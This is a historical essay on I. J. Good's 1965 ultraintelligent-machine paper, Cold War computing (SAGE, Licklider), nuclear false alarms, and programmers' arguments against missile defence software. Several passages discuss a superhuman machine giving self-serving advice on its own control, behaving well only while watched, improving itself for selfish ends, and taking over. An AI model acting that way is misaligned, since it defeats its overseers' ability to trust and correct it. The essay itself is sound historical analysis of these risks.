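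Good tried to estimate the machine's value in money. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much. That is £10¹⁷, more than 100,000 times the world's annual output at the time. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, in building it. Since a millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, the investment would pay on average if the chance of success were better than one in a billion.

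But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. This undermines his calculation. If the machine is as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as a megakeynes of good, its expected value is zero, however large the unit. He gave no figures for how likely success was compared with disaster, so his valuation shows that the stakes are enormous, which is as good a reason for caution as for spending money.

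Barrat supplies the missing premise, writing that Good felt humanity faced so many complex problems, including the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save it. This would make Good's reasoning very similar to Engelbart's, except that a machine would do the thinking instead of people with better tools. Barrat's explanation is a sensible guess, and the 1962 chapter gives it some support, but the list of problems is his own.

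Perhaps Good thought his claim about survival was too obvious to need an argument. Few readers in the early 1960s needed to be told that a nuclear war could end civilisation, whereas he complained that "highly intelligent people" kept overlooking the intelligence explosion. That would explain why he focused on it, but would not give him a reason to think that treaties or ordinary caution could not ensure survival.

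### Who manages the machine?

Good's opening sentence implies that people cannot be trusted to manage the dangers they already face, yet his proviso requires them to control a machine far cleverer than themselves. He expected the machine to help by explaining how to control it, but people could rely on the explanation only if the machine was already honest and willing to obey. Otherwise, it could give them instructions that served its own purposes.

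People can escape this circle if they can start with a weaker machine whose advice they are able to check, use it to work out how to control a slightly stronger one, and so on. Good had wanted a longer transition in 1958 for much the same reason. In 1965 he still expected a period in which people and machines would get the best intellectual results by working closely together. Newman had suggested to him as early as 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". But in his opening sentence Good made survival depend on building the machine "early", which gives anyone who believes him a reason to skip the checks.

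Good made the problem worse when he answered an objection to the intelligence explosion. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that even an egotistical machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The explosion could therefore begin even with a selfish machine, but a machine that keeps adding to itself for its own benefit is hardly docile, and Good's hopes for human survival depended on its being docile.

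Good said little about how to make an ultraintelligent machine behave well. He proposed to educate it much like a child, with reward and punishment, but that might teach it to behave well only while its teachers were watching. Wiener had explained in 1960 how easily people give a machine a purpose they do not really want. Good knew Wiener well enough to report one of his private remarks in the IBM lecture, yet the hundred or so references in the 1965 paper include nothing by Wiener.

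Good could still have defended the gamble by arguing that governments have to avoid nuclear war every year for as long as the weapons exist, but might have to get the machine right only once. This defence depends on the size of the two risks, and Good gave no figures for them. If the chance of a war that destroyed civilisation were 1 per cent a year, it would come to about 40 per cent over fifty years. A machine with a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster would then be the better bet, provided it permanently removed the danger of war. If the yearly chance of such a war were 0.1 per cent, the fifty-year risk would be about 5 per cent, and building the same machine would be much the worse bet.

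Good might also have argued that controlling a machine is a technical problem, which engineers can solve more easily than governments can settle a conflict, but that assumes only one group is building it. Two rival governments in a race would each have to decide how much time to spend on safety while the other caught up, so they would still have a political problem to solve. Good had partly recognized this in 1962, when he asked for a single oracle under the United Nations.

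### How much came from the war?

Barrat visited Virginia after Good's death in 2009 to ask his friends where the idea had come from. Golde Holtzman, a fellow statistician, told him that Good had strong feelings about the Second World War, the Holocaust and Britain's treatment of Turing, who was convicted in 1952 for a homosexual relationship. Good was Jewish, and his father had escaped from pogroms in Poland. Barrat took this as support for his link between Bletchley Park and the 1965 paper. But Holtzman did not say why Good wrote the paper, and Barrat concedes that there is "no straight conceptual line" from Bletchley Park to it.

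Barrat also gets several details wrong. He puts Good in "Hut 18" instead of Hut 8 and describes Colossus as a machine for breaking Enigma. More importantly, he says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion "was born" afterward, in the talks of 1962. Good had already described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. Barrat suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and Kennedy's assassination may have been on Good's mind as he formed the concept, but the lecture came before both. Good had also finished the first draft of the 1965 paper seven months before Kennedy died.

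The Cuban missile crisis could have influenced Good's sentence about survival. He gave the Los Angeles talk in October 1962, the month of the crisis, and the claim that humanity needs the machine to survive is absent from both the IBM lecture and the 1962 chapter. He might naturally have added it that autumn or winter. However, the only evidence for this is the dates, and no known document from the time gives his reason.

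Good's own explanation was his interest in neural networks (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). This fits the paper's contents well, since its longest section is about how groups of nerve cells might store memories. But that interest cannot be the origin of the intelligence explosion idea, which Good traced to 1951, seven years before he evaluated the Perceptron. Nor is an interest in neural networks a reason to think that humanity needs an ultraintelligent machine to survive.

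From 1948 to 1959, Good worked for GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency that succeeded Bletchley Park. Zabell quotes him as saying much later that he went back because "the Cold War was heating up" and he thought he could do more good in government. Almost nothing is public about his work there, apart from a hint that he spent some time on VENONA, an Anglo-American project to decipher Soviet messages.

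According to his MacTutor biography, Good said in the early 1950s that if he had gone back to pure mathematics, he might have discovered something so important that bad people would have done harm with it, whereas his work at GCHQ was "pointless but harmless". He was fond of jokes, and this may be one. If he meant it, he shared some of Wiener's worry about what others do with a scientist's discoveries, but drew the opposite conclusion about working for the government.

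The 1965 paper contains one more trace of defence work, a note thanking "Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA" for typing it. IDA is the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that advised the Pentagon on weapons and strategy. According to Good's curriculum vitae and the IEEE Computer Society, he was a consultant in its Communications Research Division from 1962 to 1964. The division, in Princeton, did mathematical research on codes for the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ. Neither source describes his tasks, but he most likely worked on the mathematics of codebreaking. He drafted and revised the paper while he held this post, which is enough to explain why someone at IDA typed it, so the note is not good evidence that the paper grew out of nuclear planning.

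### From "survival" to "extinction"

Five years after his famous paper, Good still hoped that machines might keep the peace, but he also worried about their dangers. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and now called for an association to deal with the dangers. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", which would use computers to help countries cooperate.

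In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton kept a copy. When Barrat asked her years later about the intelligence explosion, she recalled that Good had changed his mind, and she found the biography among his papers. Barrat published the relevant lines in his book.

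Good later recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, which said that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he compared people to lemmings.

Barrat is the only public source for these lines, but they are Good's own words, so they are better evidence than anything his friends remembered. In them, Good also comes closest to linking the survival claim to the Cold War. He described the original sentence as "his words during the Cold War". He may have meant that the Cold War was why he wrote it, or he may have been giving the date. The contrast with what he "now" suspected makes the first reading slightly more likely, though he was looking back more than thirty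 years.

Good had mentioned extermination in 1958 and had written in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, so Barrat overstates the change when he calls the note a U-turn. By 1998 Good thought the value would probably be negative. The reason he gave was international rivalry, which he had joked about in 1962 when he imagined an American and a Russian machine ending their makers' competition by joining together. He now expected competition between countries to prevent anyone from holding the machines back.

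In March 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had taught since 1967, reissued his paper as a technical report. The word "survival" was still in the first sentence, but because this was a reprint, the unchanged wording is not evidence that he had changed his mind again.

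## What did computers in nuclear defence teach the people who built them?

While Good was speculating about a machine that might save humanity, the United States was already using computers to watch for a nuclear attack. Fear of such an attack led it to fund much of the research that let people use computers through screens and keyboards. The work also taught some programmers that nobody can trust a large program until people have used it for its real job, which is impossible to rehearse when that job is fighting a nuclear war. In 1969 and again in 1985, some of them used this argument to oppose missile defence systems, which would shoot down incoming nuclear missiles.

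### From the radar to the screen

After the Soviet test of August 1949, American officials had to plan for atomic bombers flying in over the Arctic. American air defences could not have coped with many of them. Operators at each radar station telephoned what they saw on their screens to a control room, where others marked the positions by hand. A committee under George Valley, a physicist at MIT, recommended many more radars and a computer to combine their reports.

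MIT already had a suitable computer. During the war, Jay Forrester's team had begun building the Navy a flight simulator that had to respond at once when a pilot moved the controls. The project grew into a general-purpose computer called Whirlwind. By 1949 the Navy was losing patience with the cost, but after the Soviet bomb, the Air Force began sponsoring the machine for air defence. In April 1951 Whirlwind used live radar data to direct one aircraft towards another. MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory that year to develop the full system, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). The first SAGE centre began work in 1958.

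Information passed through SAGE in five steps:

1. Equipment at the radar station turned each echo into digits for direction and distance, and sent them down a telephone line to the centre.
2. The centre's computer placed the reports from all its radars on one map and matched them to the aircraft it was already tracking.
3. It drew the aircraft as symbols on the operators' screens.
4. An operator who wanted to know more about an aircraft held a light gun, a photocell shaped like a pistol, over its symbol and pulled the trigger. The computer drew the symbols one after another, so the moment when the photocell registered a flash showed which one he meant.
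5. If the aircraft seemed hostile, the computer worked out a course for a fighter to intercept it.

SAGE was nearly obsolete when it was finished, because the Soviet Union had begun to build long-range missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Its effect on computing lasted longer. Most people who used computers in the 1950s handed in a stack of punched cards and came back later for a printout, whereas a SAGE operator pointed at a screen and got an answer in seconds. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory went on to build smaller machines with displays. One of them, Ken Olsen, left in 1957 to found Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers that a single laboratory could afford.

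Forrester first needed a computer that responds immediately for the flight simulator, not for nuclear defence. But the bomb probably saved Whirlwind from cancellation, and it led to funding for a system on a scale that no university or company would have attempted.

### Licklider times himself

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider spent the war at Harvard studying how aircrew could understand speech through engine noise. He moved to MIT in 1950, helped plan the air defence project, and worked at Lincoln Laboratory on how people would use its displays.

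In the spring and summer of 1957 Licklider tried to record what he did during his working hours, and he reported the result in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He looked for information, plotted graphs, or told an assistant how to plot them. Once he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on according to how much clerical work it would take.

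If a computer had instantly done all his preparation, Licklider would have had more than six times as much time for actual thinking. He knew the evidence was thin, since he had studied only himself and had stopped keeping full records because that was becoming his main activity. Still, the figure explains what he wanted from computers better than any remark about war does.

J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers, which he compared to that between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, ask questions and judge the results, while the computer would search, calculate, plot and test their hypotheses. He contrasted this with large "semi-automatic" control systems, in which the operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. The term was also part of SAGE's full name, Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, though he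 did not mention SAGE in that passage.

Licklider's main example of why people needed faster help from computers was an imagined commander trying to direct a battle with an ordinary one. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer runs for less than six minutes and prints twenty feet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic worth simulating, and by then the battle is over. Licklider thought a military commander could not wait for a briefing the way a company president usually could. He wrote that it was easy to "overdramatize the notion of the ten-minute war", but dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes to make a critical decision.

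Like Good, Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the human brain at most things. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

### Was nuclear danger his motive?

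In October 1962 Licklider joined the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to run its work on the command and control of military forces. He recalled much later that he saw command and control as mainly a problem of how people and computers work together. That view made almost any research on interactive computing relevant to defence, and he funded a great deal of it.

Much of the money went to time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to himself. Rheingold describes a "funding blitz" that rapidly advanced time-sharing, and Engelbart was among those who benefited. Licklider also took over a large computer that IBM had built for an extension of SAGE that the Air Force had cancelled.

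Nuclear danger therefore shaped his career through budgets. There is much less evidence that it motivated him personally. In the 1960 paper, he was irritated by clerical work and excited by what people might do without it. He mentioned short wars as a practical consideration when discussing whether commanders should have to type. He did not suggest that better thinking would prevent a war. He may well have hoped so, since he had worked on air defence and knew what it was for, but he had other reasons to want a better computer.

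One sentence in the paper bears directly on nuclear risk. Licklider wanted people to handle very improbable events because the sum of their probabilities "is often much too large to neglect". If a system's designers overlooked a thousand possible events, each with a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one will happen that year is nearly 10 per cent. Seven months after the paper appeared, the American warning system encountered an event of this kind.

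### Three false alarms

The computer scientist Alan Borning collected the technical causes of several false alarms in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987). On 5 October 1960, the headquarters of NORAD, the North American air defence command, received a warning of a massive Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. The warning came from a new radar at Thule, in Greenland, that had picked up the rising moon.

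A radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and in that time the radar sent out many more pulses. The computer treated the late echoes as prompt ones from objects only a few thousand kilometres away. No part had broken, but the designers had not thought about the moon when they specified the system's behaviour, so the 99.9 per cent could reflect only the possibilities they had considered. The officers on duty had other information, including the fact that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. One of Borning's sources for the incident is a 1962 book by Edmund Berkeley.

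The alarm of 9 November 1979 came from a test tape containing data for an imaginary attack. Someone loaded it into a NORAD computer that was mistakenly connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes, and ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada. Borning attributes the alarm to human error, but the design was also at fault, because simulated missiles looked exactly like real ones on the warning screens.

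The third alarm began at 1:26 am on 3 June 1980. Screens at the bomber headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. NORAD, which was supposed to be the source of the warning, had no sign of an attack. The Omaha screens cleared and then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, while screens at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles. About a hundred B-52 crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers noticed that the displays disagreed and followed no logical pattern, and cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds.

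Engineers eventually traced the fault to one chip in a computer that passed messages from NORAD to the other headquarters. The computer constantly sent filler messages to show that the line was working. These had the same form as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it put random digits there instead. The error recurred three days later because NORAD had left the equipment unchanged, hoping it would happen again.

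A standard error check would probably have caught the mistake. In the simplest version, the sender adds an extra digit to each message so that the number of ones is always even. If a fault changes a single digit, the count becomes odd and the receiver rejects the message. Longer checks catch most larger errors too. In 1950 Richard Hamming published codes that could even correct a single wrong digit, yet thirty years later NORAD was sending warnings of nuclear war without any such check.

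The false warnings of these months also led to a phone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* calls it heart-stopping. Brzezinski was preparing to call Carter when he heard that the alarm was false.

Borning thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles on these occasions. People had enough time to doubt the computers, and the procedures required a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack. He worried more about a false alarm during a crisis, when officers would be more likely to believe it and each side would be watching the other's bombers start their engines.

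### Programmers against missile defence, 1969

In March 1969 President Nixon proposed a missile defence called Safeguard. According to *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), it would protect only selected sites needed for a US retaliatory strike. Its radars would track incoming warheads, and its computers would choose targets and guide nuclear-armed interceptors to them within minutes.

Daniel McCracken, who wrote widely used programming textbooks, organised a group called Computer Professionals Against ABM (anti-ballistic missile). Its members said they seriously doubted that the computers could do the job. The program would have to work in its first real battle, against an enemy trying to confuse it, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. Berkeley had asked his colleagues a decade earlier whether they should do military work at all. McCracken's group asked whether this system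 would work, a question people could answer without agreeing about the morality of weapons.

Licklider made a similar case in "Underestimates and Overexpectations", an essay in a 1969 book against the system. Jerome Wiesner, a former member of von Neumann's missile committee, edited the book with the lawyer Abram Chayes. Licklider argued that the planners of large programs regularly underestimated the time and money they would need and expected too much of the result. Programs became dependable after people had used them for a long time and corrected the errors that turned up, but a missile defence would have no such period of use.

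SAGE's operators could practise every day on airliners, and in the early 1960s American bombers flew mock raids against the whole air defence system. Many of the bombers got through, revealing weaknesses that the Air Force could try to correct. Safeguard could not be given the same practice, because that would have meant firing hundreds of missiles at North America.

The programmers probably had only a small effect on the decision. Physicists led the public argument, which was mostly about cost, decoys and the arms race. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard. The Army built one site, in North Dakota. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day.

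The critics' stronger claim was that nobody could know how Safeguard would perform in a large attack, and this was still true when the site closed. Any claim that the software could not be written was wrong. Safeguard's engineers wrote it, and the interceptors succeeded in many tests against single warheads over the Pacific.

The dispute was part of a wider change in the profession. The ACM, which had put Berkeley's committee on standby in 1959, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and had a special interest group on computers and society from 1969, according to *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller, 2022).

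### Why Parnas resigned

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), would use weapons in space and on the ground to destroy missiles at every stage of flight. An official study estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. Some of it would have to act within about 90 seconds of a launch, leaving people almost no time to decide.

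In May 1985 the SDI office invited David Parnas, an expert on designing large programs, to join a panel on the computing problems. The work paid $1,000 a day (Parnas, *SDI*, 1988). He resigned on 28 June, after one meeting. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called this the first known resignation by a scientist hired by the SDI office. Parnas was still a consultant to the Navy and had worked for years on software for military aircraft. He told The New York Times (1985) that scientists had a duty to tell the public they had "no technological magic" that would do what Reagan wanted.

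With his letter, Parnas sent eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He first explained how software differs from older kinds of engineering. Making a beam slightly thinner makes it slightly weaker, so an engineer can test a few sizes and trust the mathematics for the sizes in between. But changing a single digit can make a program behave completely differently, so being sure of it by testing alone would require testing every state it can be in.

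Large programs have too many states to test them all. A program that depends on 300 independent yes-or-no conditions can be in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A tester checking a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶. Programmers therefore release a program when new errors become acceptably rare, and they correct the rest as users find them. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

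He then explained why this would not work for SDI:

- The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviets could change on the day of the attack.
- The attack might destroy or jam parts of the system, and nobody could predict which parts would be left.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before it was needed.
- The battle would be over too quickly for anyone to find and repair a fault.

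Parnas did not expect new techniques to help. Mathematicians could prove that a program matched its specification, but only for programs of a few hundred lines, and the specification itself might be wrong. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) developed this point in "The Limits of Correctness", written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. At Thule, a proof would have shown only that the program matched its specification, which did not account for the moon.

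Parnas thought artificial intelligence offered little help either. The fashionable method was to ask human experts for their rules of thumb and write these into a program. He thought the results were unpredictable, and no human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so programmers had no experts to consult. "I am not a modest man", he wrote, before saying that he could not build the system himself even with all the resources he wanted.

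Parnas argued that even if the programmers got everything right by luck, the government would have no way of knowing it. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he drew the political consequence that if Americans could not trust the defence, they could not give up the threat of retaliation, and the programme would fail in its purpose even if the software happened to be perfect.

### The defenders' answer

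The rest of the panel published its findings as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It concluded that engineers could develop the necessary software "within the next several years", but only if they changed the design of the whole system. The contractors had chosen the weapons and sensors first and planned to add the software afterwards. The panel wanted groups of battle stations that could mostly act on their own. It estimated that coordinating them closely would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, while causing many of the problems with reliability and testing.

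The panel conceded that nobody could test the defence at full scale without a war, but said the same was true of America's own nuclear missiles. The Air Force trusted the missiles because each worked independently of the others. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80 hits from every 100, since one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. If battle stations were equally independent, engineers could test a few and work out how the whole system would perform.

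This is a good answer as long as the failures are independent. Suppose a defence has three layers, each of which stops 80 per cent of the warheads that reach it. Of 5,000 warheads, only 40 get through. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a shared error disables all three layers, the expected number rises to 536, and 500 of those come from the case in which every warhead gets through.

Copies of a program are especially likely to share errors. The space shuttle had four main computers so that the others could take over if one failed, but all four ran the same software. While fixing an earlier error, programmers introduced a timing error that delayed the shuttle's first launch. Borning added that battle stations could not be fully independent, because they would have to exchange information to track warheads, and the noise from one station destroying a warhead could affect another's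 sensors.

The panel also had a more modest goal than Reagan. It did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Even an untrustworthy defence can do that, but it strengthens the threat of retaliation, which Reagan had promised to replace. Much of the dispute therefore arose because the two sides disagreed about what the system was for.

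John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought SDI's critics were letting their politics influence their science. In *Statement on SDI* (JMC, 1985), an unfinished draft filed under his initials, he feared that they were "engaging in wishful thinking". He was right that no theorem rules out reliable software on this scale. He also argued that hardware had caused far more failures in the space programme than software, so there was room to spend more on programming. But NASA could test its programs in flight and postpone a launch when something looked wrong, and SDI would be able to do neither. The charge of political bias also fits Parnas poorly, since he had worked on military software for years and said he did not object to weapons development in general.

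Parnas publicly debated two former colleagues from the panel, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, at MIT in 1985. In Bowyer's simplified summary, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". Bowyer thinks Parnas was essentially right on the technical question. He also mentions Reagan supporters' argument that the programme helped bring down the Soviet Union by forcing it to respond. If so, SDI was useful as a threat, but that does not make the software more reliable. The government never built the full system.

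### From SAGE to a protest movement

The Boston chapter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) organised the MIT debate. CPSR grew out of a discussion of nuclear war that Severo Ornstein and Laura Gould began among colleagues at Xerox's research centre in California in 1981. Ornstein had started his career in the 1950s as a programmer on SAGE at Lincoln Laboratory. In 1987 CPSR gave Parnas its first Norbert Wiener Award for professional responsibility. The next two went to the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and to McCracken.

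Several CPSR members, including Ornstein and Parnas, helped Borning with his paper on the false alarms. The ACM published it in its main journal in February 1987. Berkeley's magazine, by then called *Computers and People*, had printed an article by him on the same subject in 1985.

Borning was most concerned about launch-on-warning, the policy of firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Soviet missiles took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and American radars could detect them roughly halfway through the flight. The new American Pershing II missiles in Europe might leave the Soviets 12 minutes or less after launch. More accurate missiles gave each side more reason to fear losing its own missiles on the ground, and so less time to check whether a warning was real.

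The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that would let the United States launch a limited number of missiles on warning of an attack. He calculated that random electrical noise was extremely unlikely to imitate the secret code that fired them. He estimated that even with a thousand stray signals a minute, the risk would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it "most misleading", because a mistaken launch was much more likely to begin in some other way. For example, the sensors might be wrong, or the Soviets might see the missiles coming and fire back before anyone could call off the attack.

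People can also misread a situation even when no computer is involved. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. One American general reportedly feared that the combination would set off NATO's war plan. Borning thought that later, faster and more complicated systems would make such coincidences more dangerous.

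Borning did not want to remove computers from nuclear forces. He thought that was impossible, and he noted that they also helped governments verify arms control agreements. He recommended better engineering and policies that would give leaders more time. But from studying how programs fail, he concluded that no improvement could guarantee that the systems would always work, and that nuclear war was "a political problem". Bush had reached much the same view by 1944, when he looked for safety in international inspection.

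### What Weizenbaum would not give to a machine

Joseph Weizenbaum spoke alongside Parnas at the MIT debate. According to Bowyer, in *Video Review*, he too argued that nobody can write software for a system whose requirements cannot be known in advance. But his main objection to handing decisions to computers was moral, and would have applied even if the software worked.

Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 to a Jewish family that escaped to the United States in 1936. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed statements into questions. It ran on MIT's time-sharing system, which ARPA funded. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought similar programs might treat patients.

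In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculating which option best meets a given standard, from choosing, which requires judgement about what matters. He thought people acquire that judgement by living a human life. He concluded that computers should not replace judges or therapists, and that people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make computers wise.

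Weizenbaum also objected to uses of computers that might have irreversible and unforeseen side effects. One of his examples was automatic speech recognition, which ARPA was supporting partly so that officers could give spoken orders to weapons. Licklider had recommended the same technology in 1960 for commanders who had no time to learn to type. Weizenbaum feared that governments would use it to monitor telephone calls.

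In the book, Weizenbaum also warned about large programs that no one understands any more. He quoted Wiener's 1960 argument that people may understand a machine too late to stop it, and added that officials can hide behind such machines. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon's computers had produced false reports that concealed the secret bombing of Cambodia, and people who trusted the printouts passed the reports on.

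Weizenbaum's rule is easiest to accept when a machine is unreliable. The officers who cancelled the alert in June 1980 used common sense that their computers lacked. The rule is harder to accept when a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. If it could tell swans from jets better than a tired officer, refusing to use it might make an accidental war more likely. He could have accepted its help in identifying the swans while still insisting that a person choose whether to fire. That distinction is hard to maintain when the person has only a few minutes to decide and no information except what the machine provides.

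By the 1980s Weizenbaum was more directly concerned with weapons. In an interview with MIT's student newspaper, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), he called the computer "the beating heart" of virtually every modern military system apart from the foot soldier. The following year, in his essay "Not Without Us", he told computer scientists that the arms race could not continue without their cooperation, as Berkeley had said of missiles in 1958.

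Weizenbaum connected these views with his childhood, mainly in later interviews. He recalled that during the Vietnam War, when MIT was doing a great deal of military research, the behaviour of German academics under Hitler weighed on him heavily, and he felt he could not watch his own university behave the same way. This is a recollection, but it fits what he wrote in 1976, that each person must act as if the future of humanity depended on him. By this account, Weizenbaum was thinking of professors who had gone on with their ordinary work, whereas Wiener had reacted to Hiroshima.

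## Did most founders of AI share these fears?

People remember Wiener, Berkeley and Weizenbaum partly because they warned of catastrophe, so a history built around them will make the pioneers of computing look frightened even if most of them were not. Most of the researchers who founded artificial intelligence as a field in the 1950s had served in the armed forces, done war research or relied on military funding, but little that they wrote suggests that fear of nuclear war drew them to AI. Herbert Simon took the bomb seriously and thought that fear of automation was a distraction from it. The main exception is Edward Fredkin, an Air Force veteran who worried about both war and machines.

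### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from an August 1955 proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month, ten-person study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The four applicants were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky of Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester of IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it". They thought the main obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write the programs.

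The proposal does not mention war, survival or danger. Self-improving machines are the fifth of its seven topics and get three sentences, which mainly say that some schemes exist and deserve more study. Three years later, Good thought such machines could lead to the extermination of humanity.

Each of the four also described his own plans. Minsky wanted a machine that learned by trial and error to meet a "criterion of success", and that tested solutions on an internal model of its surroundings before acting. He did not ask what would happen if someone gave it the wrong criterion, which was Wiener's main worry by 1959. Shannon wanted to start with machines in simple surroundings that were not "hostile", and McCarthy and colleagues discussed hostility only towards the machine. Rochester hoped to make a computer original by extending the Monte Carlo method from Los Alamos, which he treated purely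 as a mathematical technique.

A grant application is unlikely to reveal fears, because applicants rarely tell a funder that their project might be dangerous. But a charitable foundation might have liked to hear that thinking machines would help prevent a war, and the four applicants did not claim this either.

McCarthy's later recollections are consistent with the proposal. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) traced the idea of thinking machines to religion, science fiction, Leibniz and Babbage, and said that wartime electronics and control systems had inspired many more people to take it up. He took the idea of a summer study from one that RAND had reportedly run successfully on a defence topic. By this account, the war and the Cold War supplied technology and a way of organising research, but not the purpose. His memory for details was imperfect, however, as he misremembered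 the sum requested as $15,000.

After the summer, the organisers circulated a list of 47 people interested in the subject. Six had addresses at military or defence organisations: two at RAND, two at Lincoln Laboratory, one at Hughes Aircraft and one at an Air Force base. John Kemeny, a Dartmouth mathematician, had worked on calculations at Los Alamos. The list included Ashby and Wiener's engineer Bigelow, but not Wiener, von Neumann, Good or Berkeley.

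### Five founders and the bomb

Like Wiener, Shannon worked on anti-aircraft prediction during the war. He also worked on secret communications, and afterwards he advised the government on codes. But he did not share Wiener's alarm about machines. He once said he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was "rooting for the machines". In the 1980s he joked that progress in AI might begin to phase out the "stupid, entropy-increasing, and militant human race". He evidently had war in mind, but he was joking about the danger from humans rather than from machines.

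McCarthy served briefly in the Army and took his degree at the California Institute of Technology in 1948. His laboratory at Stanford later depended heavily on ARPA funding. When Weizenbaum published his book of warnings in 1976, McCarthy called it "moralistic and incoherent". McCarthy saw some need for care in designing intelligent machines, though, and argued in the 1990s against giving robots human-like emotions. This was engineering advice, and he did not connect it with nuclear war.

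Minsky, like Engelbart, joined the Navy near the end of the war and trained in electronics. The Navy paid for the learning machine he built in 1951, which contained a part from a bomber's automatic pilot. *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (Alwis, 2023) quotes an interview in which Michael Arbib, who worked in Cambridge as a research assistant, recalled that "the Navy and other agencies gave lots of money to MIT".

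Minsky eventually wrote about dangerous machines. In a 1966 article he predicted that programs able to improve themselves would start a rapid evolution, after which the world would not be the same. In his 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, he warned that a small design mistake might lead powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours. This is close to Wiener's argument, but Minsky used examples from fiction, including *Colossus*, the novel about merged defence computers. He wrote the afterword almost thirty years after Dartmouth, so it is poor evidence of why he entered the field.

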